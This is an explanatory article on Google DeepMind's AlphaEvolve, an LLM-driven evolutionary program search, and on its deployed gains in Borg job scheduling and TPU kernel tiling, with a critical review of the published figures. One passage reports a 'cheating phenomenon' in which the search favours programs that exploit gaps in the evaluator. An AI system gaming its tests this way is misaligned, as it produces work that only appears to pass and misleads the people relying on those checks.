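# AlphaEvolve and the automated optimization of Google's training and data-center infrastructure

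## How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that improves computer programs by trial and selection. A large language model proposes a change to a program, an automatic test runs and scores the changed program, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. Computer scientists call this procedure evolutionary search. Google DeepMind's blog post *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system on 14 May 2025. A white paper by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery*, gives the details. Two of its authors, Alexander Novikov and Matej Balog, designed and wrote AlphaEvolve's first version.

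AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models, and Google has used it to improve the infrastructure that trains and runs them. When it announced AlphaEvolve, Google reported that the system's programs recover, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a core component of its infrastructure and a regular tool in the design of new chips. Outside customers can also use it through a Google Cloud service that Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) introduced in December 2025.

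### The computing stack

Many programs share the same machines in Google's data centers, and a system called Borg assigns computing jobs to those machines. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. Borg divides the machines into cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. To place a task, it finds the machines in the cell that meet the task's requirements and have room for it, then scores those machines and picks one. Poor choices leave stranded resources, meaning free capacity of one kind (such as processor time) that no job can use because the machine has run out of another (such as memory). The scoring formula is a heuristic, a short rule that gives a good answer quickly without guaranteeing the best one. Packing jobs onto machines is a version of the bin-packing problem, a classic hard problem, so nobody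 expects the rule to be perfect.

Google trains Gemini on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips that it designs itself. Much of the work on these chips is done by kernels, which are small, heavily used programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Google's engineers build Gemini with JAX, a Python framework for numerical computing, and write its custom kernels in Pallas, a JAX extension. A compiler called XLA then translates the code in several stages into instructions for a particular chip.

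Novikov and colleagues picked four targets in this stack: Borg's scoring rule, a matrix-multiplication kernel, an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU, and the compiler's output for attention, the core operation of today's language models. All four run repeatedly over long periods, so even small percentage savings add up.

### One turn of the loop

A run starts from a working program supplied by the user, who puts the comment lines `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END` around each stretch of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The code outside the markers is a fixed skeleton that calls the evolving parts. The code inside can be as crude as a one-line function that returns a constant, but the program must be complete so that the user's evaluation function can run it.

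The evaluator is an automatic test, written by people, that runs a candidate program and returns its scores. It is usually a Python function named `evaluate`. Formally, it is a function $h$ that maps a program to a set of numbers, where higher is better. Some evaluators are very short. In a search for the largest graph with a given property, the evaluator runs the candidate to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. Others train an entire machine-learning model and measure its performance.

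Novikov and colleagues illustrate one turn of the search with a made-up task, improving a small image classifier. The controller first samples the database of earlier programs for one parent, the program to modify, and a few "inspirations", other programs that did well and may hold useful ideas. In the illustration, the parent has an accuracy of 0.862, and the older program beside it has 0.796.

The system builds a prompt from these two programs. The prompt contains their code and scores, an instruction to act as an expert developer, and a request for a new idea. Users can add equations, explanations or whole research papers. They can also list alternative phrasings, from which the system picks at random so that Gemini does not keep getting the same prompt. Gemini can also write some of the instructions, which then evolve in a separate database.

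Gemini returns a short rationale and a list of edits. Each edit has a SEARCH part, which copies a passage of the current program exactly, and a REPLACE part with the new text. In the classifier example, one edit replaces three blocks of the network with six, and another swaps the training algorithm for a variant that discourages large weights. This format lets Gemini make small changes to a long file without rewriting the rest. If the code is very short or is better rewritten from scratch, the user can have Gemini write out the whole block instead.

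The controller applies the edits to the parent to produce a child program, sends the child to the evaluator, and stores it in the database with its scores. The child may be a parent or an inspiration in a later turn. Many turns overlap. The designers tuned the pipeline to test as many ideas as possible within a computing budget, even if each one takes longer.

During a run, AlphaEvolve builds up a store of scored programs, which influence Gemini only through the prompt. The model's weights do not change. Novikov and colleagues mention training the next generation of models on the results as a natural next step, so any benefit to Gemini from the 2025 version came through better infrastructure.

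The 2025 system combined two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so it raises the number of candidates per hour, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better suggestions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a follow-up on mathematical problems, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) noticed that runs with only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones, perhaps because weaker models propose different ideas.

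### Scoring the candidates and keeping variety

Most candidate programs fail, and fully testing each one would waste computing time. AlphaEvolve therefore lets the user set up an "evaluation cascade" of test cases in order of increasing difficulty. A candidate moves to the next stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones. A small initial trial catches programs that crash. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours testing a candidate that survives, with the work spread over many machines so that the next generation is not delayed for days.

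An evaluator may return several scores, such as speed on different kinds of input. Novikov and colleagues found that using extra scores often improves the result even when the user cares about only one. They suggest this may be because programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, and showing Gemini a mixture of them in the prompt leads to more varied proposals. A separate call to a language model can also grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as the simplicity of the code.

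A search that always builds on its best program gets stuck when every small change makes that program worse, and it never develops different designs that start out weaker. The database therefore has to keep a variety of programs, including some unusual ones that perform only moderately well. The white paper has only one sentence on how the database does this, and it names two inspirations for the method.

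One is MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into a grid by their traits and keeps the best one in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of such traits. When candidates are sorted by length, each program competes with others of similar length.

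The other is the island model, which splits the population into groups that evolve separately. AlphaEvolve took it from FunSearch, its predecessor at Google DeepMind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe FunSearch's version in full in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. In that version, every island begins with a copy of the user's program. Every four hours, the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

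Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input and picks group $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of programs on the island, and $T_0$ and $N$ are settings. When the temperature $T$ is high, weak groups are picked nearly as often as strong ones. As the island fills up, $T$ falls and the choice narrows to the highest-scoring groups, until $n$ reaches a multiple of $N$ and $T$ jumps back up. Within the chosen group, shorter programs are more likely to be picked. AlphaEvolve's settings may differ, but it has to make the same trade-off between exploring weaker programs and building on the best ones.

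### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, already had the basic loop. It sampled good programs, showed them to a language model, and tested the programs the model wrote. It worked on a smaller scale. Its prompt contained two earlier versions of one function and an empty third version for the model to fill in. Novikov and colleagues compare FunSearch with AlphaEvolve in a table, given here in slightly plainer words.

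| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | a single function | an entire file of code |
| Length of evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to test one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a larger model | none | better results |
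| Content of the prompt | earlier solutions only | background material and feedback as well |
| Goals | one score | several at once |

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, but it may not use less compute overall. A million FunSearch candidates at the full 20 minutes each would take about 330,000 processor-hours. At 100 compute-hours per candidate, AlphaEvolve would reach the same total after about 3,300 candidates. Both calculations use the maximum time per candidate, and many tests finish in seconds. Because it needs fewer samples, AlphaEvolve can use slower tests. A search that needs a million attempts cannot time each one for hours on real chips.

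Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a fast code-writing model, and saw little difference when they changed models. Novikov and colleagues, by contrast, report that AlphaEvolve does better as the model inside it improves. If that holds up, improving Gemini also improves the tool Google uses to make Gemini cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve's loop one at a time and report that performance fell each time.

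FunSearch had also been applied to a problem close to Borg's, called online bin packing. Items of various sizes arrive one by one, and a rule must put each into a bin immediately while using as few bins as possible. A common rule, "best fit", chooses the fullest bin in which the item still fits. FunSearch instead evolved a function that scores every bin, and the item goes into the highest-scoring one. The rules it found put an item in a nearly full bin only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise left a larger space that a later item might fill. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that this approach used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. On the smallest standard benchmark the gap was much smaller, 5.30% against 5.81%. These tests used generated data and items measured in only one dimension, whereas a machine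 in a data center can run out of either processor time or memory.

AlphaEvolve's users also have more choice in what kind of program to evolve. FunSearch evolved programs that construct an answer directly, whereas Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for one. Each candidate gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds. A single slow call to Gemini can therefore produce a program that runs millions of quick trials. Programs that make large, rough improvements score well early in a run, and programs that make small refinements score well later, so the final answer often comes from a chain of specialised search programs. The evolved programs are hard to interpret, but this matters little when the user wants only the object.

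The mathematical results are the easiest part of AlphaEvolve's record for outsiders to check, since anyone can verify a better construction. The best known is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search procedure that found a method taking 48 for matrices of complex numbers. (Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, which is what makes Strassen's useful.) On a set of over 50 open problems, the system matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%, often narrowly. In eleven dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres around a central one, where the record was 592. Georgiev and colleagues later tried 67 problems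 and published the failures too. In 2026 Znews' *Google gây sốc* reported that the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers, quantities from the study of networks, had each been improved by one. Gemini's faster training came from a better way to cut a multiplication into pieces, with the arithmetic unchanged, rather than from any of these results. But Georgiev and colleagues' description of the problems AlphaEvolve does best on also fits engineering quite well. The answers were already within reach of standard ideas, but nobody had found them because the right combination took too much time and effort to look for.

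### What people have to supply

In the white paper's overview diagram, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". People decide what counts as better, write an evaluator to measure it, and provide a first program, which AlphaEvolve then tries to improve.

Accounts differ on how much work AlphaEvolve requires from people. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a mathematical problem usually takes no more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent significant effort over many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and learning to reward the right things. I see no real conflict between the two accounts.

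A first specification can be quick to write, but it takes months to discover from the search results that it described the wrong goal.

AlphaEvolve also does better when the prompt includes expert knowledge. Georgiev and colleagues had it look for small Nikodym sets, a kind of point set in a finite geometry. Without hints, it found only sets much larger than the best known. They then reran the experiment and told it that a construction of the smaller size was possible, but not how to build one. The search improved immediately and eventually reached that size in several different ways. In their experience, subject experts always got much better results than users without that background.

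Mistakes in the evaluator do the most damage, because the search favors programs that score well even if they exploit a flaw in the test. Georgiev and colleagues saw this repeatedly and call it a "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a function must be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it only at a grid of points. A function that dips below zero between those points will pass, and may get the top score. An evaluator for a data-center scheduler carries the same risk, because it doesn't score programs on anything the simulator leaves out.

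A usable evaluator must also score slightly better programs above slightly worse ones. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, the obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch. Georgiev and colleagues got faster and better results with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which gives credit for near misses. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope for a similar reason, since it is unclear how to give partial marks to an unfinished proof.

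AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator, which Novikov and colleagues name as its main limitation. They leave out tasks that require experiments by hand, which excludes much of the natural sciences. Google's infrastructure is better suited to automatic evaluation, because engineers can time a kernel on a real chip and test a scheduling rule against records of past workloads. Google had a tool for such tests on Borg by 2015, when Verma and colleagues described Fauxmaster, a simulator that contained a complete copy of the production code for Borg's central controller and could replay saved states of real cells.

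## The scheduling rule that recovered data-center compute

### Packing jobs that have two sizes

Packing jobs onto machines is harder than the one-dimensional bin packing on which FunSearch did well, because each job needs both processor time and memory. In a made-up example, two empty machines each have 16 processor cores (CPUs) and 64 GB of memory. Four memory-heavy jobs arrive, each needing 2 CPUs and 16 GB, followed by four that each need 6 CPUs and 16 GB. Together, the eight jobs need all the CPUs and memory on both machines.

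Best fit, the fullest-first rule that FunSearch beat, puts all four memory-heavy jobs on the first machine, which uses up its memory and leaves 8 CPUs stranded. The second machine then takes two of the later jobs and has 4 CPUs left, too few for a third. The last two jobs have to wait, although the two machines together have exactly the 12 CPUs and 32 GB free that those jobs need. All eight jobs would have run if each machine had taken two of each kind. But the jobs arrive one at a time, and the scheduler has to place each one without knowing what comes next.

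Google had already worked on Borg's approach to this problem for years, so AlphaEvolve had to improve on an established solution. According to Verma and colleagues, Borg's first scoring formula, which Google's engineers sometimes called "worst fit", spread jobs across all the machines. This left room for sudden increases in load but fragmented the free space, which made it hard to place jobs that needed most of a machine. Best fit keeps some machines empty for large jobs, but it causes trouble when users underestimate what a job needs, and it hurts small batch jobs that run on leftover capacity. By 2015 Borg used a hybrid formula, meant to reduce stranded resources, that packed machines 3–5% more efficiently than best fit.

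### The evolved rule

The rule that AlphaEvolve found, which Novikov and colleagues print in full, fits in seven lines of Python. For each machine that could take the job, it computes

$$c = \frac{\text{CPU required}}{\text{CPU free}}, \qquad m = \frac{\text{memory required}}{\text{memory free}},$$

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The highest score wins, meaning the one closest to zero. Here $c$ and $m$ are the shares of the machine's free CPU and free memory that the job would take. (The code calls them "residuals", a confusing name, since they measure what the job uses and not what remains.)

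The first two terms, $c + m$, are small when the job takes up little of the free space. For a job that fits, their sum is at most 2. The other two terms measure how badly the job's shape matches the shape of the free space, which is easier to see after rearranging the first of them:

$$\frac{m}{c} = \frac{\text{memory required} \,/\, \text{CPU required}}{\text{memory free} \,/\, \text{CPU free}}.$$

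The ratio $m/c$ is the job's memory per CPU divided by the machine's free memory per CPU. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1, and $m/c + c/m$ takes its smallest possible value, 2. The job then uses CPU and memory in the same proportion as the machine has them free, so the ratio of free memory to free CPU stays the same. The sum grows without limit as the mismatch increases in either direction.

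The table gives the scores of five machines for a job that needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB.

| Free before | $c$ | $m$ | $c + m$ | $m/c + c/m$ | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 CPUs, 160 GB | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | −2.20 | 36 CPUs, 144 GB |
| 40 CPUs, 80 GB | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.50 | −2.80 | 36 CPUs, 64 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −3.00 | 4 CPUs, 16 GB |
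| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −4.00 | nothing |
| 16 CPUs, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 3.51 | −4.56 | 12 CPUs, 4 GB |

The machine with 16 CPUs and 20 GB ranks last because the job would leave it with 12 CPUs and hardly any memory. Among machines with free CPU and memory in the same proportion as the job's request, the one with the most free space ranks first. Extra free space can also make up for a moderate mismatch. The machine with 40 CPUs and 80 GB has half as much memory per CPU as the job requests, yet it ranks above the perfectly matched machine with 8 CPUs and 32 GB. However, once the two ratios differ by a factor of more than about 3.7, the mismatch terms alone exceed 4, and the machine ranks below every well-matched machine, however little free space those machines have.

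This rule places all eight jobs. The second memory-heavy job scores −3.24 on the machine that already has one and −2.88 on the empty machine, so it goes to the empty one. The next two jobs also go to different machines, and the last four fill both machines exactly.

Best fit would do better if a job that needs a whole machine arrived after the four memory-heavy ones, because it would still have an empty machine and the evolved rule would not. Oddly, the table also gives a score of only −4 to the machine with exactly 4 CPUs and 16 GB free, which the job would fill completely. On its own, the formula looks rather like the "worst fit" that Google had moved away from, with a strong penalty for mismatched shapes added.

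The formula can hardly be the only thing that determines how Borg packs machines, because Google puts a high value on empty ones. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024), which describes a different change to Borg's scheduling, estimates that one extra percentage point of empty machines can be worth 1% of a cluster's capacity, because Google can power those machines down or use them elsewhere. Other parts of Borg's scoring presumably help keep machines empty, and Novikov and colleagues do say that Borg weighs other objectives alongside the new score. They don't explain why this formula works well, beyond describing it as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity.

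### From the simulator to the fleet

AlphaEvolve started its search from the rule that Borg was already using. Novikov and colleagues scored each candidate in a simulator of Google's data centers, using historical snapshots of the jobs and machines across the fleet. Because such a search can produce a rule that works well only on those snapshots, they also tested the evolved rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the production rule there too, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide compute, which would otherwise be stranded.

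The rollout carried little risk of breaking anything because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable. A bad formula could have stranded more capacity and delayed jobs, but it could not have sent a job to a machine without the memory or hardware it needed.

The rule's influence may be narrower still. When Borg places virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent, it compares possible hosts on one criterion at a time and uses the next criterion only to break ties. Ling and colleagues put packing near the end of the list of criteria, where a new packing rule cannot worsen anything Google ranks above it, such as spreading tasks out so that one failure does not stop them all. If the evolved rule has the same position, it chooses only among machines that are tied on all the more important criteria.

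Google had also tried deep reinforcement learning on the same problem, which trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Google DeepMind (2023) described using this method to optimize data centers after its success in the game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero. According to AIPressRoom's repost of that article, AlphaZero could reduce the amount of underused hardware in Borg by up to 19% in production trials.

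The 19% and 0.7% figures measure different things. The 19% is the best result from some trials, as a share of the underused hardware, while the 0.7% is an average share of the whole fleet. If underused hardware made up 3.7% of the fleet, a 19% cut in it would equal 0.7% of the fleet, but Google has not published what share of its fleet is underused.

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's code performed better than a deep reinforcement learning approach, but they give no numbers for the comparison and do not say whether the approach was AlphaZero. They also favor the code because engineers can read it, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. An engineer can check why a job went to a particular machine by redoing the sum by hand, which nobody can do with a large neural network. Google still uses some machine learning in Borg. Ling and colleagues built a model directly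 into Borg's program to predict how long each virtual machine will run. Each prediction takes about nine microseconds.

In their announcement of 14 May 2025, Novikov and colleagues said the rule had been in production for over a year, so Google had deployed it by mid-May 2024. They credit it to an early version of AlphaEvolve but do not describe how that version differed from the one in the white paper. The early version may well have used weaker models than the Gemini 2.0 pair. The rule therefore shows what a simpler AlphaEvolve could do, but it is little evidence of the value of the features added later. Outsiders learned of this fleet-wide gain at least a year late, and they could be just as far behind on newer ones.

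### What the 0.7% measures

Whether capacity is stranded depends on which jobs might still arrive. In the last row of the table, 12 CPUs and 4 GB remain, which is too little for another job of the same size but enough for one that needs 2 CPUs and 1 GB. Measuring stranded capacity therefore requires assuming some mix of future jobs.

Ling and colleagues explain how Google measures stranding for virtual machines. Engineers simulate adding a representative mix of virtual machines until no more fit, then count whatever is still free as stranded. By this measure, reducing stranding by one percentage point gives 1% more usable capacity. Novikov and colleagues do not say how they measured their own result. If they used the same method, the 0.7% means that the stranded share of the fleet fell by 0.7 percentage points, for instance from 5% to 4.3%.

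Recovered capacity only helps where machines are close to full, because in a half-empty data center the next job will fit under almost any scheduling rule. The gain is also a one-time increase. "Continuously recovers" means that the 0.7% lasts as long as the rule keeps working, not that Google gains another 0.7% each year, so the gain has to be compared with the continuing growth of the fleet.

The figure also combines memory and processor capacity in one percentage. A rule could recover a lot of one and very little of the other, and the average would depend on how Google weighs them. Novikov and colleagues give only the combined figure for "compute resources", while Ling and colleagues report the two separately for their own change.

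Recovering 0.7% of the fleet's compute does not imply 0.7% more TPU time for training Gemini. The formula includes only CPU and memory, and a stranded CPU in an ordinary server cannot do a TPU's work. This is an inference from the formula, since Google has not published a breakdown by type of machine. Some of the recovered capacity may help AI work indirectly, because training also needs ordinary processors to prepare data, but nobody outside Google can say how much.

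### How far to trust the figure

Google is the only source for the 0.7%. Novikov and colleagues do not report the level of stranding before and after the change, an error range or the measurement dates, and no outside auditor has published a check. Soon after the announcement, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the work in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). He called the infrastructure gains impressive but said he could not evaluate them in depth, partly because Google had given too little information and partly because he was not an expert in the area. He also asked how much human time and computing went into AlphaEvolve's results and how many attempts they took. Google has not answered that for the scheduling rule, so outsiders cannot compare the saving with the time and computing spent finding the rule.

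It isn't clear which rule the new one replaced, because Novikov and colleagues mention only "the existing one in production". Ling and colleagues describe a packing method for virtual machines called Waste Minimization, which Borg had adopted several years earlier in place of best fit. It tries to leave free space in the shapes that future workloads are likely to need, and it can account for solid-state storage as well as CPU and memory. Waste Minimization and the replaced rule may handle different jobs, since most of Borg's work ran outside virtual machines when Verma and colleagues described it in 2015.

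Measuring such a change in live data centers is difficult because the workload and the number of machines keep changing for other reasons. Ling and colleagues therefore split the machines in some pools into two halves and used their new scheduling method on only one. In three pools tested this way, the share of empty machines rose by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points. Google's stranding measure is accurate only for a whole pool, so to measure stranding they switched an entire pool to the new method and compared it with a statistical forecast of what would have happened otherwise. Stranded CPU fell by 3% (95% confidence interval 0.49% to 5.5%) and stranded memory fell by 2% (0.23% to 3.8%).

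These intervals show roughly how hard it is to detect an effect of 0.7%. If the percentages are points of capacity, as the paper's wording suggests, the CPU estimate for that one pool was uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, more than three times the effect of AlphaEvolve's rule. Averaging over 50 independent, equally noisy pools would shrink the uncertainty to about 0.35 points. Google's fleet is very large, so it could plausibly measure 0.7% with reasonable precision, and publishing the error range would settle whether it did.

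Google introduced the method described in *LAVA* for one family of virtual machines around the end of 2023, and AlphaEvolve's rule was in production by May 2024. Both affect how well Borg packs machines, so anyone who simply compared packing before and after that period could credit one change with part of the other's gain. Google's engineers surely knew about both changes, but Novikov and colleagues don't describe how they separated the effects.

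A scheduling rule that does well on average can still do badly on some workloads. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) examined scheduling rules that were written by a language model and selected by a search for their average performance. In one task, which used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the rules decided which requests to admit to a batch of limited size on an AI chip. They beat first-come, first-served by about 30% on average but did worse than it on 7.5% of the request streams. Over the worst 5% of streams, they lost by an average of 9.2%. Most of the losses came on short streams, where the rules turned away low-value requests and waited for better ones that never arrived.

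Their remedy is to compare the new rule $H'$ with the old rule $H$ on the same workload $I$. With both results expressed as costs, the difference is

$$\Delta(I) = H'(I) - H(I),$$

and a negative value means that the new rule did better. The search then minimizes the average of $\Delta$ over the worst 5% of workloads. If even that average is below zero, the overall average must be below zero too, since it can't be higher than the average of the worst cases. On the admission task, rules chosen this way did worse than first-come, first-served on fewer than 0.01% of streams. The price was a smaller average gain, about 12%.

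Results on packing virtual machines, the closest of their tasks to Borg's, are more reassuring for Google. The rules chosen for their average still improved on the old rule over their worst 5% of inputs, although Karimi and colleagues' method made that improvement 25% larger. So there is no particular reason to think that AlphaEvolve's rule does serious harm in some of Google's data centers, but an average gain of 0.7% could include larger gains in most cells and losses in a few. Google can presumably check, because it tested the old and new rules on the same recent workloads.

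Nothing published since the announcement has added to the evidence for the 0.7% figure. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated it in December 2025 when they introduced the Google Cloud service, but they gave no new measurement. A review of AlphaEvolve's results by Novikov and colleagues in May 2026 lists several newer infrastructure gains but omits the scheduling figure. A new measurement would be useful because a rule tailored to the workloads of 2024 or earlier may suit today's mix of jobs less well. The formula is public, so other companies can try it on their own workloads.

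At the launch, VentureBeat called the gain "staggering" at Google's scale but did not estimate its value in dollars. Live in the Future's *Google's Algorithm-Writing AI Improved the Model That Powers It. Nobody Noticed* puts AlphaEvolve's compute savings at $500 million a year and calls the estimate conservative. If all of that came from the scheduling rule, and each recovered CPU were worth its full share of the fleet's cost, the fleet would cost about $71 billion a year to own and run. Google has not published that cost or how much hardware the rule saved it from buying. Without those numbers, the $500 million is a guess and should not count as evidence of what the rule achieved.

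## Faster kernels and shorter model training

AlphaEvolve's second deployed result is a change to how one matrix-multiplication kernel divides up its work on the TPUs that train Gemini. Google says this shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

### Cutting a multiplication into tiles

An AI chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems for TPU kernels, reports that one recent chip, the TPU v6e, performs up to 918 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but its main memory delivers only 1,640 gigabytes per second. To keep the arithmetic units busy, a program has to do about 560 operations for every byte it fetches from main memory. The chip also has a much faster memory next to the arithmetic units, but this holds only 128 MiB (about 134 million bytes).

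Suppose a kernel has to multiply two square matrices, each with $n = 8{,}192$ rows and columns. In 16-bit numbers, each matrix takes up 128 MiB, so a single one would fill the fast memory. The kernel therefore computes the result one block, or tile, at a time. For a tile with $b$ rows and $b$ columns, it needs $b$ rows of the first matrix and $b$ columns of the second, which it fetches piece by piece. That is $2bn$ numbers, or $4bn$ bytes. The result contains $(n/b)^2$ tiles, so the kernel fetches

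$$4bn \times \left(\frac{n}{b}\right)^2 = \frac{4n^3}{b} \text{ bytes.}$$

The arithmetic takes about $2n^3$ operations regardless of tile size, which gives $b/2$ operations per byte. To reach 560 operations per byte, the tiles need at least about 1,120 rows and columns. The table shows the ideal times on a v6e, excluding the time to write the result back.

| Tile size | Data fetched | Time to fetch | Time for arithmetic |
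|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 17.2 GB | 10.5 ms | 1.2 ms |
| 512 × 512 | 4.3 GB | 2.6 ms | 1.2 ms |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 1.1 GB | 0.7 ms | 1.2 ms |

A good kernel fetches the next tiles while it computes on the current ones, so the slower of the two steps determines its speed. With the smallest tiles, the arithmetic units would be idle almost 90% of the time.

Larger tiles have drawbacks too. They take up fast memory that neighboring operations may need, and they fit some matrices badly. If a matrix has 2,100 rows and the tiles have 2,048, the second row of tiles contains only 52 rows of real data. A kernel that pads those tiles to full size wastes nearly half its arithmetic. Two tiles of 1,056 rows would cover the same matrix with only 12 rows of padding. The kernel's author also has to choose a third number, the length of the pieces to fetch. Novikov and colleagues add that the best choice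 depends on the shapes that suit the chip's matrix unit, any extra operations built into the kernel, and details of the compiler.

XLA makes these choices in ordinary JAX code, while Pallas leaves them to the person writing the kernel. According to *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026), Pallas gives explicit control over memory and computation, and a separate compiler called Mosaic compiles its kernels without the full XLA process. The choices can greatly affect speed. Tschand and colleagues tried a total of 203 settings on eight expert-written public kernels, and the best setting made one of them 2.79 times as fast as its default.

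Engineers usually pick tile sizes in one of two ways. In autotuning, a program tries many sizes on the chip and keeps the fastest. Helion, a language for writing kernels described in PyTorch's *Helion on TPU*, does this for different input shapes. But each new shape needs a new search, which holds up researchers who keep changing the dimensions of their models. Alternatively, an expert can write a rule that calculates the tile sizes from the shape of the input. Such a rule works immediately for any shape, but writing a good one requires understanding the kernel and the chip deeply. Google's experts had written one for an important kernel in Gemini's training, and Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve look for a better one.

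### The search for a tiling rule

Novikov and colleagues automatically collected realistic input shapes from the kernel's users. They gave half of the shapes to the search and kept the other half to test the finished rule. The evaluator ran the kernel on real TPUs with each candidate rule's tile sizes and measured the runtime.

AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes and not the multiplication itself, so a bad candidate could make the kernel slow but not mathematically wrong. (Cutting up a long sum differently can slightly change how the computer rounds it, but this happens with any change of tile size.)

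The resulting rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Google has put the rule into production.

The design is fairly strong because run times were measured on real hardware, so simulator errors could not mislead the search, and AlphaEvolve's rule was compared with one that experts had written for the same kernel. However, the test shapes came from the same users as the search shapes, so the results show only that the rule works on inputs like those in use at the time. It may not work for a future model with different dimensions.

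The average is also less informative than it looks. Novikov and colleagues describe it as an average "across all kernels", but don't say whether it covers only the test shapes or whether it counts every shape equally. If it does, a large gain on a rarely used shape would raise the average while saving hardly any training time. They also don't name the Gemini model or the TPU generation. They published the scheduling rule in full but not the tiling rule, so nobody outside Google can time the tiling rule. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated the 23% and 1% figures unchanged when they offered AlphaEvolve to Google Cloud customers.

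### Why a 23% faster kernel saves 1%

Speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that this part takes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a kernel takes up a share $p$ of the training time and becomes $s$ times as fast, then

$$\text{new time} = (1 - p) + \frac{p}{s}, \qquad \text{time saved} = p\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right),$$

with both times expressed as fractions of the old training time.

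The two published figures therefore reveal roughly how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took, although the answer depends on what "23% speedup" means. If the kernel does 23% more work per second, then $s = 1.23$ and

$$p = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 5.3\%.$$

If the kernel takes 23% less time, then its original share of training time is $p = 0.01/0.23 \approx 4.3\%$. Google's engineers do not always use "speedup" in the same way. *MaxKernel*, a Google post about a later system for writing kernels, calls a drop from 3.12 to 2.856 milliseconds an "8.7% speedup". That is roughly the cut in time, while the rate of work rose by a little over 9%.

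On the first reading, doubling the kernel's original speed would save 2.7% of the training time, and making it ten times as fast would save 4.8%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 5.3%, or 4.3% on the second reading. These numbers are approximate because the "1%" may be rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share of training time on the first reading was between 2.7% and 8%.

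Repeating the same improvement also saves less time each time. After the first speedup, the kernel takes up only about 4.4% of the shortened training time, so a second 23% speedup would save 0.8%. To save much more, Google would have to speed up many other parts of training.

Gemini's training presumably handles many matrix multiplications with other code, which would explain why the share is only 5% even though these multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a language model. The XLA compiler already does well on large, regular multiplications. Tschand and colleagues measured it at about 79% of the chip's peak speed on one taken from Meta's Llama 3.1, and an expert-written kernel did no better. A perfect kernel could be only 1.27 times as fast there. AlphaEvolve probably found its 23% speedup on multiplications of more awkward shapes, where the experts' rule left considerable room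 for improvement.

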